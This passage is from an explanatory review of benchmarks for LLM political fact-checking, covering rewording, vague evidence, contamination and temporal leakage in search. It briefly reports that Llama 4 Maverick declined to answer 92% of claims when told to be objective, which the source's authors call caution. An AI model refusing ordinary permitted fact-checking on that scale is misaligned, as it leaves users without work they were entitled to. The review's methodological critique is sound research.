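| Overloaded context | Also mentions the period's electrical inventions and suggests that it may have happened in Europe | 30.1% | 35.2% | 32.6% |

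Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 84.4% on the originals but only to 32.4% on the versions with distracting alternatives. Gemini, which had written the distracting versions, answered 32.0% of them correctly.

Replacing a name with a description is milder than entity masking, because a good description still identifies one person. In Platner's claim, Collins could become "the Republican senator from the only state that borders exactly one other state". The claim would still be about her and its verdict would still be Mostly True, but a model would need an extra step to work out who she is.

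The more elaborate versions sometimes change the original question. One base question asks for the capital of Australia. The version with distracting alternatives asks whether the country's federal city has more people than a city known for horse racing, or whether it rivals a harbour city with a famous building. The natural answer is that Canberra is smaller than Melbourne and Sydney, but the answer key still lists "Canberra", which doesn't answer the new question. Ghosh and colleagues present this as a successful rewrite. They also report strong agreement between two annotators, with a kappa of 0.862, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But two annotators can agree and still both miss a change in what the question asks.

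The scoring method may add to the drop. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so "Pope, and his relative" is wrong when the key says "Pope". Long, roundabout questions probably lead to longer answers, which fail this test even when they contain the right name.

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change to political material. To see whether political language affects a model's judgement of truth, they swapped one word in a German claim for a softer or harsher one, such as "social contributions" for a word that translates roughly as "forced levies". The word pairs came from published lists and GPT-4o mini, and the claims came from newspapers, tweets and a collection of fact-checks.

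The swaps produced 3,677 pairs of claims, but annotators confirmed that both versions stated the same fact in only 930. One annotator accepted 31.4% of the pairs, and a second accepted 80.5% of those. The annotators rejected a swap between "social assistance" and "Hartz IV", for example, because Hartz IV was only one kind of social assistance. Strict rules, such as excluding words inside quotations and official titles, caused some of the rejections. Still, a tester who swapped the words automatically and kept the old labels could not have been sure that the labels still applied to about three-quarters of the pairs.

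Six models judged each claim three times, answering "true" or "false". Whether the new word leaned left or right reliably affected only three models' answers, and not always in the same direction. Whether it was judgemental affected all six. Jakob and colleagues estimate that a claim a model would otherwise call true half the time would be called true between 11% and 35% of the time after the swap, depending on the model. Telling the models to be objective did not remove the effect, but it caused Llama 4 Maverick to give no usable answer to 92% of the claims. Jakob and colleagues optimistically interpret this as caution about missing context.

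The lower ratings for claims with loaded language don't necessarily show that it distracts models from the facts, because a loaded word can also change the claim. Annotators were told to treat two claims as equivalent if the new word was the old one with a judgement added, as when "government" became "puppet government". But "the puppet government raised taxes" contains an accusation that "the government raised taxes" does not. A model that answers "false" may be rejecting the accusation, as some human fact-checkers would. Jakob and colleagues mention a related explanation for the lower ratings after rewording, which is that changing a word in a true sentence is more likely to make it false than changing a word in a false sentence is to make it true.

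The labels in PolBiX are also weaker than a fact-checker's verdicts. Of the 577 claims labelled true, 567 are sentences from newspapers with a reputation for quality, and the researchers assumed these sentences were accurate. Only 172 of the 930 claims come from the fact-check collection. Weak labels matter less here than in an ordinary benchmark, because PolBiX measures how much a model's answer changes between two wordings of a claim.

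### Vague evidence

A model that searches the web or receives documents can also encounter vagueness in those sources. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested how models report political parties' positions. For each question, a model received a passage explaining a party's view on a policy and had to state that view. The 485 passages came from the official voting-advice websites for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In the vague condition, the question stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the passage so that it no longer showed which side the party was on.

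The rewriter used one of five evasions that will be familiar from political interviews:

- calling the issue a top priority without saying what the party would do about it
- demanding reviews and proper procedures
- setting the risks against the need to act
- presenting a balance between two of the party's values
- making support depend on a condition that nobody can measure

The correct answer is then that the passage does not reveal the party's position. Three current models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, scored an average of 97% on the clear German passages and 85% on the vague ones. These scores combine accuracy, neutrality and suitable caution, so they don't show how often the models missed the main point. Only 61% of the answers to vague passages mentioned the passage's limits, and about 24% added claims that it did not support. When the researchers removed the passage,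 GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. A vague text on the right subject seems more likely than no text to lead to a confident but unfounded answer.

A model's answers may depend partly on what it learned about a party in training. Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" slightly improved accuracy and caution on the vague passages for most parties. For BSW, a new German party, the change reduced both with two of the models, so the names alone can't explain the results.

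Some of the errors may also be fair readings of the text. In the published example, the original passage says that the German conservatives, CDU/CSU, support military aid to Ukraine. The rewritten version calls the question of diplomatic, financial or military support a core task for the party and stresses Ukraine's importance for peace in Europe. Many readers would conclude that the party is in favour. A model that says so goes beyond the literal text but has arguably understood what it implies. Three language models did the scoring without human validation, so the 85% doesn't separate reasonable inferences from invented positions.

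### Why a score falls after rewording

A model may score lower on reworded claims for at least three reasons. It may lack the facts, and have got the original claim right by luck or by recognising the quotation. It may know the facts but misunderstand the new wording. Or its answer may be correct, because the rewording changed the claim and the old verdict no longer applies. This is the equivalence problem, and a test that keeps the old verdicts counts the correct answer as an error.

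The most direct way to check whether a reworded claim keeps its meaning is to ask people. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, using claims from scientific papers that a model had to compare with a table or figure. Language models had reworded the claims, for example to sound more cautious or more impressive to reviewers. Four researchers examined 282 rewrites and judged 81.8% consistent with the original. The share ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for those that only gained a decorative word.

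The raters often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. Their kappa was only 0.25, while Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.71. If two raters each answer "same meaning" 82% of the time, they will agree on about 70% of the claims even if they answer at random. A kappa of 0.25 then means that they agreed on about 78%, and an AC1 of 0.71 gives about 80%. The raters therefore disagreed on roughly one claim in five, and a drop of a few points in a model's accuracy could easily come from such claims.

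In this study, most of the 11 open models showed no significant loss of accuracy, and correcting the grammar had little effect on their confidence. With cautious wording, the models' average probability that a claim was supported rose by 0.02 to 0.06 when the evidence did support it, and by 0.02 to 0.09 when it did not. Some of this increase is reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is easier to satisfy than "46.6%". But adding "approximately" should not make a claim more believable when the evidence clearly contradicts it. Using a harmless rewrite, such as a grammar correction, as a control shows how much of a change comes from rewording alone.

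Equivalence ratings can change how a score is interpreted. Suppose a model correctly judges 80 of 100 political claims in their original wording and 62 after rewording, but human raters decide that 18 of the rewrites no longer make the same claim.

| Raters' judgement | Claims | Matches the key, original wording | Matches the key, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim | 82 | 65 | 59 |
| Different claim | 18 | 15 | 3 |
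| All | 100 | 80 | 62 |

Accuracy fell by 18 points overall, but 12 of those points come from the 18 claims whose old verdict may no longer be right. On the other 82 claims, accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, a loss of six correct answers, and only that loss is good evidence of a fault in the model.

To find out what went wrong in those six cases, a tester can ask for the underlying fact in plain words. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, used this design to study how models respond to false assumptions about German parties. They asked plainly whether the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls within the EU, which it does. They also asked whether voters resented the fact that it does not favour them. A good answer to the second question points out that its premise is false.

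GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the plain questions correctly but rejected the false premise in only 38.1% of its answers to the loaded ones. It accepted the premise in 41.4%, and the rest were imprecise. Missing knowledge explains only part of this failure, because even when GPT-4o had answered all six plain versions of a question correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions.

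Plain questions also need care, because GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". A tester who asked only "yes" questions would overestimate its accuracy. For Platner's claim, the plain question could be how often Collins sided with Trump in the 2025 votes that CQ Roll Call analysed. A model that answers "about 95%" but then rates a reworded version of the claim False has probably either misread the rewording or detected a change that the tester missed. Asking the model to restate the claim in its own words before giving a verdict would help show which of these happened.

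On a six-step scale, a small change in wording can alter a claim's verdict even when its meaning seems the same. If a tester added "in 2025" to Platner's claim, most raters who had read PolitiFact's article would say that it meant the same, because PolitiFact took him to be talking about that year. But the new version needs less clarification, so an editor might be more inclined to rate it True. The strictest check is therefore to have experienced fact-checkers rate the reworded claim using the original evidence, without seeing the old rating. That is expensive, but a tester could limit it to the claims on which a model's answer changed, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how often the old verdict no longer fits.

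## Verdicts the model remembers or can look up

A clearly worded claim is still a poor test if the model already has the answer, whether through contamination or evidence leakage. Contamination means that the model absorbed the verdict, or the facts that settle it, during training. Evidence leakage means that documents supplied by researchers or found by the model on the web reveal the verdict. For Platner's claim about Collins, training text that includes Sherman's article would be contamination, and a web search that returns the article would be leakage.

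Testing on new claims should prevent contamination but not leakage, because a new claim's fact-check can appear in the evidence as soon as it is published. Removing fact-checks from the evidence prevents leakage, but the model may still have memorized verdicts during training.

### Claims from before and after the cutoff

One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on claims made before and after its knowledge cutoff. If memory was helping, accuracy should fall after that date. Results differ, even for the same model. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. In the 30-language collection of Saju and colleagues, it rose from 72.57% before the cutoff to 80.45% after, and GPT-3.5's rose even more, from 66.05% to 79.75%. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* found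 no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on PolitiFact claims.

One reason for the disagreement is that the claims also change over time. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) used 9,244 PolitiFact items from June 2015 to August 2024. Models without web access did increasingly well on newer items, even those published after the models' release. The researchers concluded that detecting recent false items on PolitiFact takes less knowledge and more pattern recognition and common sense. The archive's growing share of False verdicts also helps any model that leans towards "false".

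Refusals can distort the comparison too. Saju and colleagues apparently leave declined claims out of their accuracy figures, so a model that declined the hardest new claims would appear to improve. They also warn that a claim made after the cutoff may be about an earlier event covered in the model's training data.

Rothermel and colleagues balanced VERITAS so that half the claims in each quarter are "intact" (accurate and not misleading) and half are "compromised". To test models across time, they took 100 claims from each of 25 quarters and asked the models to rate each one from −1 (compromised) to +1 (intact) without searching. They scored the answers by mean squared error, so a confident answer at the wrong end of the scale has a squared error of up to 4, while answering 0 ("not enough information") to every claim gives a mean of at most 1.

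The average error rose from roughly 0.6 before the models' cutoffs to more than 0.8 after them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Newer quarters contain more videos, which are harder to check, but the error also rose on text-only claims. This is better evidence that models do worse after their cutoffs than the comparisons in which the mix of verdicts changes, although newer claims could still be harder in other ways.

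On claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every tested model's cutoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro without search had an error of 0.05 on compromised claims but 1.21 on intact ones. It would have done better on the intact claims by always answering "not enough information". Apparently it treated reports of events missing from its training data as made up. A benchmark with few true claims would hide this problem.

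### Writing the fact-check from memory

Dates are a crude guide to what a model has learned. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead tested what each model could recall about each claim. They used 491 claims from AVeriTeC, none later than October 2020, and a newer set, ClaimReview2025Q4, of 901 English-language claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed between October and December 2025. The latest known training cutoff among their six models was August 2025.

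The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a claim and writes a fact-checking article about it without looking anything up.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts short evidence statements from this article and from the human fact-checkers' article.
3. A program pairs the statements from the two articles so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using each statement at most once.
4. The program divides this total by the number of statements in the human article. If the result reaches a threshold, it flags the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

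In symbols, the score is:

s = (1 / |E|) × max Σ f(ẽ, e) × X(ẽ, e)

E is the set of statements in the human article, and |E| is their number. The sum runs over every combination of a statement ẽ from the model's article and a statement e from the human one, and f measures how similar they are. X is 1 if the program has paired the two and 0 otherwise, and "max" means the program chooses the pairing that makes the sum largest.

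Here is how this might work for Platner's claim. The human statements below come from Sherman's article, while the model's statements and the similarities are invented.

| Human article | Paired statement from the model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Collins backed Trump on 94.6% of the 2025 votes analysed | Collins usually votes with her party | 0.40 |
| She backed him on about 90% of votes in his first term | In his first term she sided with him about nine times in ten | 0.85 |
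| She voted to convict him in 2021 | She voted "guilty" in the 2021 impeachment trial | 0.90 |
| She voted against the One Big Beautiful Bill in 2025 | She opposed the One Big Beautiful Bill | 0.85 |

The similarities add up to 3.00, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the program would flag the claim, even though the model lacks the one figure the claim is about. The score gives every statement equal weight, so it measures how much background a model can recall, not whether it can settle the claim.

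He and colleagues used three versions of f. One, METEOR, compares the words of two statements, and its threshold was 0.25. The other two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when sentences have similar meanings. To set the threshold for these, two people with training in journalism or fact-checking judged 180 of the new claims. A threshold of 0.6 matched their judgements best, but its results still differed from theirs on 18% of the claims with one embedding model and 24% with the other. To be cautious, the researchers counted a claim as contaminated only if all three versions flagged it.

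By this count, 17.09% to 29.30% of the new claims were potentially contaminated, depending on the model. The researchers then had each model check all the claims with DEFAME, a fact-checking system that lets a model search the web, and compared each model's results on the flagged claims with its results on the rest.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Claims flagged | Accuracy: flagged / other | Macro-F1: flagged / other |
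|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 61.0% / 52.9% | 57.7 / 52.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 56.4 / 46.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 71.4% / 60.9% | 61.1 / 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 74.6% / 66.8% | 61.2 / 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3% | 57.9% / 52.9% | 54.8 / 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 74.6% / 63.7% | 57.5 / 47.2 |

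Every model did better on its flagged claims. The largest difference in macro-F1 was 11.34 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash, while the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek could be due to chance. The 11.34 points, which He and colleagues describe as inflation, are the gap between flagged and unflagged claims. The effect on a benchmark score is much smaller because most claims are not flagged. Based on the table, leaving out the flagged claims would lower a model's overall accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 points.

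Memory may not fully explain the gap either. Facts that a model can recall have usually been reported on many websites, so they are also easier to find by searching. Qwen changed direction in its searches 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per other claim. He and colleagues think that memory guided the model to the right evidence, but it would also change direction less often if evidence on the flagged claims were easier to find.

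GPT-4o mini's results also suggest that the method picks up something other than recent training data. Its cutoff is almost two years earlier than GPT-5.2's, yet the program flagged more claims for it. The average similarity on the two embedding measures was only 6 to 11 points lower for the late-2025 claims than for AVeriTeC's, which all the models could have read about. Two articles about the same claim will always have something in common, so it would help to know how similar they are when the writer of one lacks the facts.

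In a final test, the researchers kept only the 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any of the six models. Macro-F1 ranged from 39.14% for GPT-4o mini to 55.93% for DeepSeek. Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of these claims, so always answering "refuted" would give 68% accuracy, above the best model's 64%, but a macro-F1 of only 27%. Only 19 of the claims were supported, so DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.2 (51.66%) may be due to chance.

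For five of the six models, macro-F1 on these 154 claims was within about three points of macro-F1 on the "other" claims in the table. The stricter filter therefore seems to have removed little further help from memory, and the scores are probably low because new claims are hard to check, even with a search engine.

### Old facts that settle new claims

He and colleagues looked at four claims that every measure flagged for every model. Fact-checkers published all four reviews in late 2025, but the facts were older:

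- Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 that requires emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. (True, and Wikipedia covers the law at length.)
- An English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. (Basically true. Scarborough did so in 2022.)
- UK residents over 60 can get a free lifetime TV licence. (False. Since 2020 the free licence has been for people over 75 who receive Pension Credit, a state benefit.)
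- Barron Trump announced that he would run for the Senate in 2028. (False.)

The Barron Trump claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining two old facts: he was born in March 2006, and the US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. He was therefore too young to serve, which makes an announcement very unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because an ineligible person can still announce a campaign.

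Whether answering from old facts counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. He and colleagues want to measure how well systems find and weigh evidence about emerging events, so a claim that needs no search doesn't serve their purpose. But someone who asks a chatbot about TV licences mainly wants a correct answer, and human fact-checkers also rely on what they already know. A model that works out Barron Trump's age has checked the claim, unlike one that repeats a memorised "False". The pipeline can't distinguish the two cases because it checks the model's article for the evidence, not for a memorised verdict.

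A model that remembers the TV licence rule can also do well on a test, but its answer will be wrong once the government or the BBC changes the rule. A test on claims whose facts have recently changed would show whether a model's answers reflect the change, which matters more to users than whether it needed a search in 2025.

Even a claim nobody has made before may be easy to reject. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 AI-invented false claims about eight events, chosen because the model did not appear to have reliable knowledge of them. Asked to state the basis for each verdict, the model reported having none for 55–63% of the claims about four of the events, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Baltimore bridge, but for 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the Forum are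 much older than the 2024 meeting, so general knowledge (for example, that the Forum doesn't implant microchips) or familiarity with these theories is often enough to reject a new claim. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but the large difference between events is plausible. A benchmark of new claims about familiar conspiracy theories would therefore be much easier than one about an unexpected accident.

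### Testing before a verdict exists

The safest way to keep a model from remembering or looking up a verdict is to test it before anyone has published one. Xu and Yan (2025) did this in one part of *TripleFact*. Every six hours for a week, they collected trending topics and posts from X. GPT-4o mini turned the posts into claims, and the tested models judged them using the top ten Google results. The researchers added the correct labels several days later, once fact-checkers had reached a consensus. This prevents both contamination and leakage. However, fact-checkers probably ignore most posts on X, and Xu and Yan acknowledge that a consensus may be slow to form on new claims.

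They combined this with two other parts, a set of 200 news stories that they wrote themselves in the style of PolitiFact's recent checks and an updated version of Liar in which invented names replaced the real ones. The combined score is:

T = (1 + B) × (H + L) / 2

H is the score on the handwritten stories, and L is the score on the live claims. B is the change in accuracy on the Liar statements when invented names replace the original ones. If accuracy falls, B is negative and lowers the total.

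To see how contamination affects the score, researchers trained GPT-4o mini further on material from the test. In the most extreme version, this material included all the test items with their labels.

| | H | L | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.62 | +0.03 | 0.53 |
| Trained on all test items and labels | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.18 | 0.56 |

The score on the live claims rose by 23 points without the model becoming any better at checking claims. This is more direct evidence of what contamination can do than comparisons of old and new claims, because only the training differed. The combined score hardly moved, but only because the penalty B happened to be about as large as the gains in H and L. Xu and Yan take this stability as proof that the combined score resists contamination. But the penalty comes from a different set of claims than the gains, so the two might not cancel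 out in another model or with another kind of contamination. As with entity masking, a drop in accuracy after the names change may reflect lost information, not memorised verdicts.

The benchmark *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses new claims and gives the model the evidence available at different stages of a news story, so the correct answer at an early stage can be that nobody can tell yet. In tests of 22 models, the more capable ones recognised claims that couldn't yet be judged. PolitiFact's archive can't test this ability because it has no "cannot tell" rating.

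### Evidence that gives away the verdict

Many benchmarks supply evidence with each claim, and the easiest source is the fact-checkers' article, which also contains the verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* deliberately supplies summaries of fact-checks, but other datasets include the verdict by accident. In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) measured how much this matters using Politi-Fact-Only, a set of 2,982 PolitiFact claims spread almost evenly over five labels.

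Three annotators read each article and deleted everything that revealed the verdict or came from the fact-checker's own analysis. In an article about a Facebook post that claimed to show a pile-up in Eminence, Indiana, they removed the sentence saying that the picture was "being mischaracterized" and the remark that the photo does not show Indiana. They kept the fact that a photographer took it in Fort Worth, Texas, in February 2021, so a model must infer from the location that the claim is wrong. Cleaning took 20 to 25 minutes per article and about three months in all.

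Shukla and colleagues gave three small models the claims with both versions of the evidence. The table shows their macro-F1.

| Model | Full article text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Gemma went from first place to last, so its lead came from the commentary. The average loss depends on the version of the paper and on the models. The July 2025 preprint reports a loss of 22% in macro-F1, but its table shows an average loss of about 26 points in macro-F1 and 22 in micro-F1. Another version of the paper gives 11.39%. These differences matter less than the fact that every model in the table scored lower.

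The researchers' own system, which breaks a claim into questions and answers them one at a time, lost less. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its macro-F1 was 0.45 with the full articles and 0.38 with the cleaned ones. When the model answered the questions from memory, it scored 0.26 in one run and 0.22 in another on essentially the same claims, so differences of a few points may be noise. If we take these figures at face value, about a third of the full articles' improvement over memory came from the fact-checkers' commentary.

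However, the cleaning may have introduced a new clue. The annotators removed 25% of the text for false claims but only 10% for true ones, since rejecting a claim usually takes more commentary. The evidence for false claims was slightly longer on average than the evidence for true ones before the cleaning (788 tokens, or word pieces, against 760), but clearly shorter afterwards (590 against 682). A program trained on these texts could use their length to guess the verdict.

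The cleaned text also gives a system an advantage over a reporter starting from scratch, because somebody had already found the photographer and established where he took the picture. Even if these facts existed before the claim, somebody selected them afterward. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* gives an idea of how much such selection helps. When a system had to find its evidence in a full collection of documents instead of in passages that annotators had picked out, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

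### Evidence from after the claim

Evidence can give a model an unfair advantage even if it doesn't contain a fact-checker's words. In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that Covid-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. It allowed them again in May 2021, after the theory had begun to attract serious attention. A model that reads articles from 2021 has information that a checker in 2020 lacked, and it may be marked wrong for reaching a conclusion that fits the later evidence.

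Besides testing what models remember by hiding names, Lu and Setiawan measured how much evidence from after a claim's date helps. AVeriTeC includes web evidence for each claim but not a publication date for every page, so they looked for dates in web addresses and page data. They also removed links to fact-checking sites. They then gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim, drawn once from everything available and once only from evidence that demonstrably existed by the date of the claim.

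| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, evidence of any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| With some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| With no such evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Overall, accuracy was 0.782 with earlier evidence and 0.844 with evidence of any date, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding. About 4.9 of those points come from the 54% of claims for which the researchers could not find any evidence with an early enough date. For these claims, the model had nothing to read in one condition and up to five pieces of evidence in the other, so the comparison mostly shows that evidence helps, and the full gap should not be attributed to hindsight.

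For the remaining claims, which have evidence in both conditions, the gap is 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because their filter also removed pages that had no usable date but may have been published before the claim. The limit applies only to this group. Some of the evidence for the other 54% was probably also published after the claim, and how much it contributed to the nine-point gain is unknown.

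Missing dates are a bigger problem in this experiment than late ones. Only 40% of the evidence had a reliable publication date, and 19% of that was published after the claim. The filter removed 68% of the evidence that the model would otherwise have read, so most of what it removed must have been undated. The experiment shows that ignoring dates raises AVeriTeC scores, but a good estimate of how much hindsight contributes would need better dates.

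On QuanTemp++, a collection of claims that involve numbers, the gap was practically zero (0.05 points). Only 4% of its evidence is later than the claim, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same evidence in both conditions, so this result does not show that models ignore later evidence. How much a benchmark leaks depends mainly on how its makers collected the evidence.

### Why date filters on searches fail

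When a model searches the live web, a tester can tell the search engine to return only pages from before the claim. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. They searched Google and DuckDuckGo with the date limit set to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and used a language model to check the pages for later information.

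For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer. For 41% and 55%, a page stated the answer outright. The later information got in through several kinds of page:

- pages whose owners had updated them since publication, such as a database of missile launches from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023
- old articles next to links to new ones, such as a 2016 article with a snippet about a 2023 launch
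- pages that gave a wrong date for their last update
- timelines that ran past the date limit without mentioning an event, which suggested that it had not happened

The same things could happen with Platner's claim. A search limited to pages from before 9 June 2026 might return a 2025 article on Collins with a link beside it to PolitiFact's new check, whose headline quotes the claim. Blocking PolitiFact's site would not help, because the link is on another site.

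To measure how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast the answers to 93 questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. With leak-free pages the model scored 0.24, no better than without any pages. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer, it scored 0.11. The effect on fact-checking could be smaller, because many facts behind a political claim already exist at the date limit, while the answer to a forecasting question does not. But El Lahib and colleagues note that some claim-checking studies have relied on the same kind of filter.

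Older claims are probably worse affected. With a date limit in 2021 or 2022, 46–48% of the pages contained information from after the limit, compared with 27–28% for limits in 2025. The pages had more time to change after the earlier limits. PolitiFact's archive includes claims from as early as 2007.

Search rankings can also leak later information, even when the results are restricted to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google ranks old pages with its current algorithm. A search for "jan 6" restricted to articles from before 2020 put US-related results near the top, although that date only became shorthand for the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The researchers strongly suspect that later knowledge shaped the ranking, but they can't prove it from outside Google.

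Checking the content of each result works better than trusting its date. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, filters the search results before the model sees them. In a sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, a language model found 137 (1.37%) that still stated facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no others among 1,000 of the remaining results. The rate per page is low, but if a model reads 20 pages per claim and the leaks are spread at random, it will see at least one leak on about 24% of claims. Many of those leaks will have nothing to do with the claim being checked.

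El Lahib and colleagues recommend giving models a frozen copy of the web with reliable dates instead of a live search. For political claims, somebody would have to save the relevant pages before fact-checkers publish their verdicts, without knowing which claims they will check.

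## What models score from memory, with search and with fact-checks supplied

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by DeVerna and colleagues, is the largest test of models from memory, with search and with fact-checks supplied. It did not try to keep published verdicts from the models. In the search condition, models could search the whole web, including PolitiFact's site. In a further condition, they were given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The main comparison covered 15 models and 6,137 claims, with the six Truth-O-Meter ratings and "Not enough information" as possible answers.

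The table shows macro-F1 over the six ratings. A program that always answered "False" would score 0.08. (The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that search the web are separate models, which brings the 13 rows to 15.)

| Model | Memory | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
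| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 | – |
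| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

### From memory

Without search or summaries, GPT-4o gave the published rating for 27% of the claims, less than the 31% it would have matched by always answering "False". The best model, o1, reached 42%. The smallest Llama's precision and recall suggest that it answered "Mostly False" to roughly 70% of the claims and "True" to almost none.

The models also cannot have memorised PolitiFact's ratings for even half of the claims, or they would have scored far higher. Their scores barely changed with the year of the claim, although the oldest fact-checks had been online for 17 years.

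Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did slightly better on the whole. Compared with the standard model from the same company, o1 gained 0.12, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.06 and o3-mini gained 0.01, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 0.03. DeVerna and colleagues give the average gain as 0.06, which appears to leave out the loss. Including it brings the average to 0.04. One would expect a small gain when the model lacks a fact it needs, because reasoning can't supply Susan Collins's voting record for 2025 if the model has never come across it.

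### With web search

DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which understates the gain for GPT-4o, whose score almost tripled. Both Gemini models scored worse with search. Their answers almost never contained a link (14 of 6,137 for Flash and none for Flash Thinking), so Google's search tool may have contributed little to them.

The search version of GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim it was judging in 46% of its answers. That article states the rating, so this is evidence leakage. The model matched 77% of the verdicts overall. Even if it was right every time it cited the matching article, it was still right on about 57% of the other claims, more than double its accuracy from memory. Some of that gain must come from reading other evidence, but some may come from PolitiFact pages that the model read without citing, or from other fact-checkers' rulings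 on the same claim.

The older study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, removed PolitiFact from the search results. DeVerna and colleagues describe its six-rating results as low and inconsistent, with accuracy from 0 to 86% depending on the rating. Its models were much weaker, so blocking alone can't explain the difference between the two studies. Running the newer search models with PolitiFact and its competitors blocked would have shown how well they do without a published ruling.

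Searching for longer does not reliably make up for missing evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared a system that searches once with an agent that decides what to look up next and makes eight to eleven model calls per claim. The agent found complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search did. Its accuracy was four and six points higher on two collections and five points lower on a third, but all of these differences could be due to chance. On AVeriTeC, most errors occurred where a page the human annotators had cited was missing or not retrieved. But accuracy also fell considerably on claims for which all the cited pages were available, because the system still had to pick them out from everything else.

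### Which sources the models cited

DeVerna and colleagues found that the two GPT search models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and the top ten also included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN, senate.gov and cdc.gov. More than a third of the answers given without summaries cited nothing.

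They then looked up two scores for each site. The first is a reliability rating from 0 to 100 from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study by Stanford, the lead author's institution, nearly 99% of the cited sources counted as generally credible. The second score measures political leaning, from −1 for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter to +1 for sites that only Republicans shared. The most common score was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own. The cited sources still leaned left when the researchers removed PolitiFact, and when they used a different list of reliability ratings.

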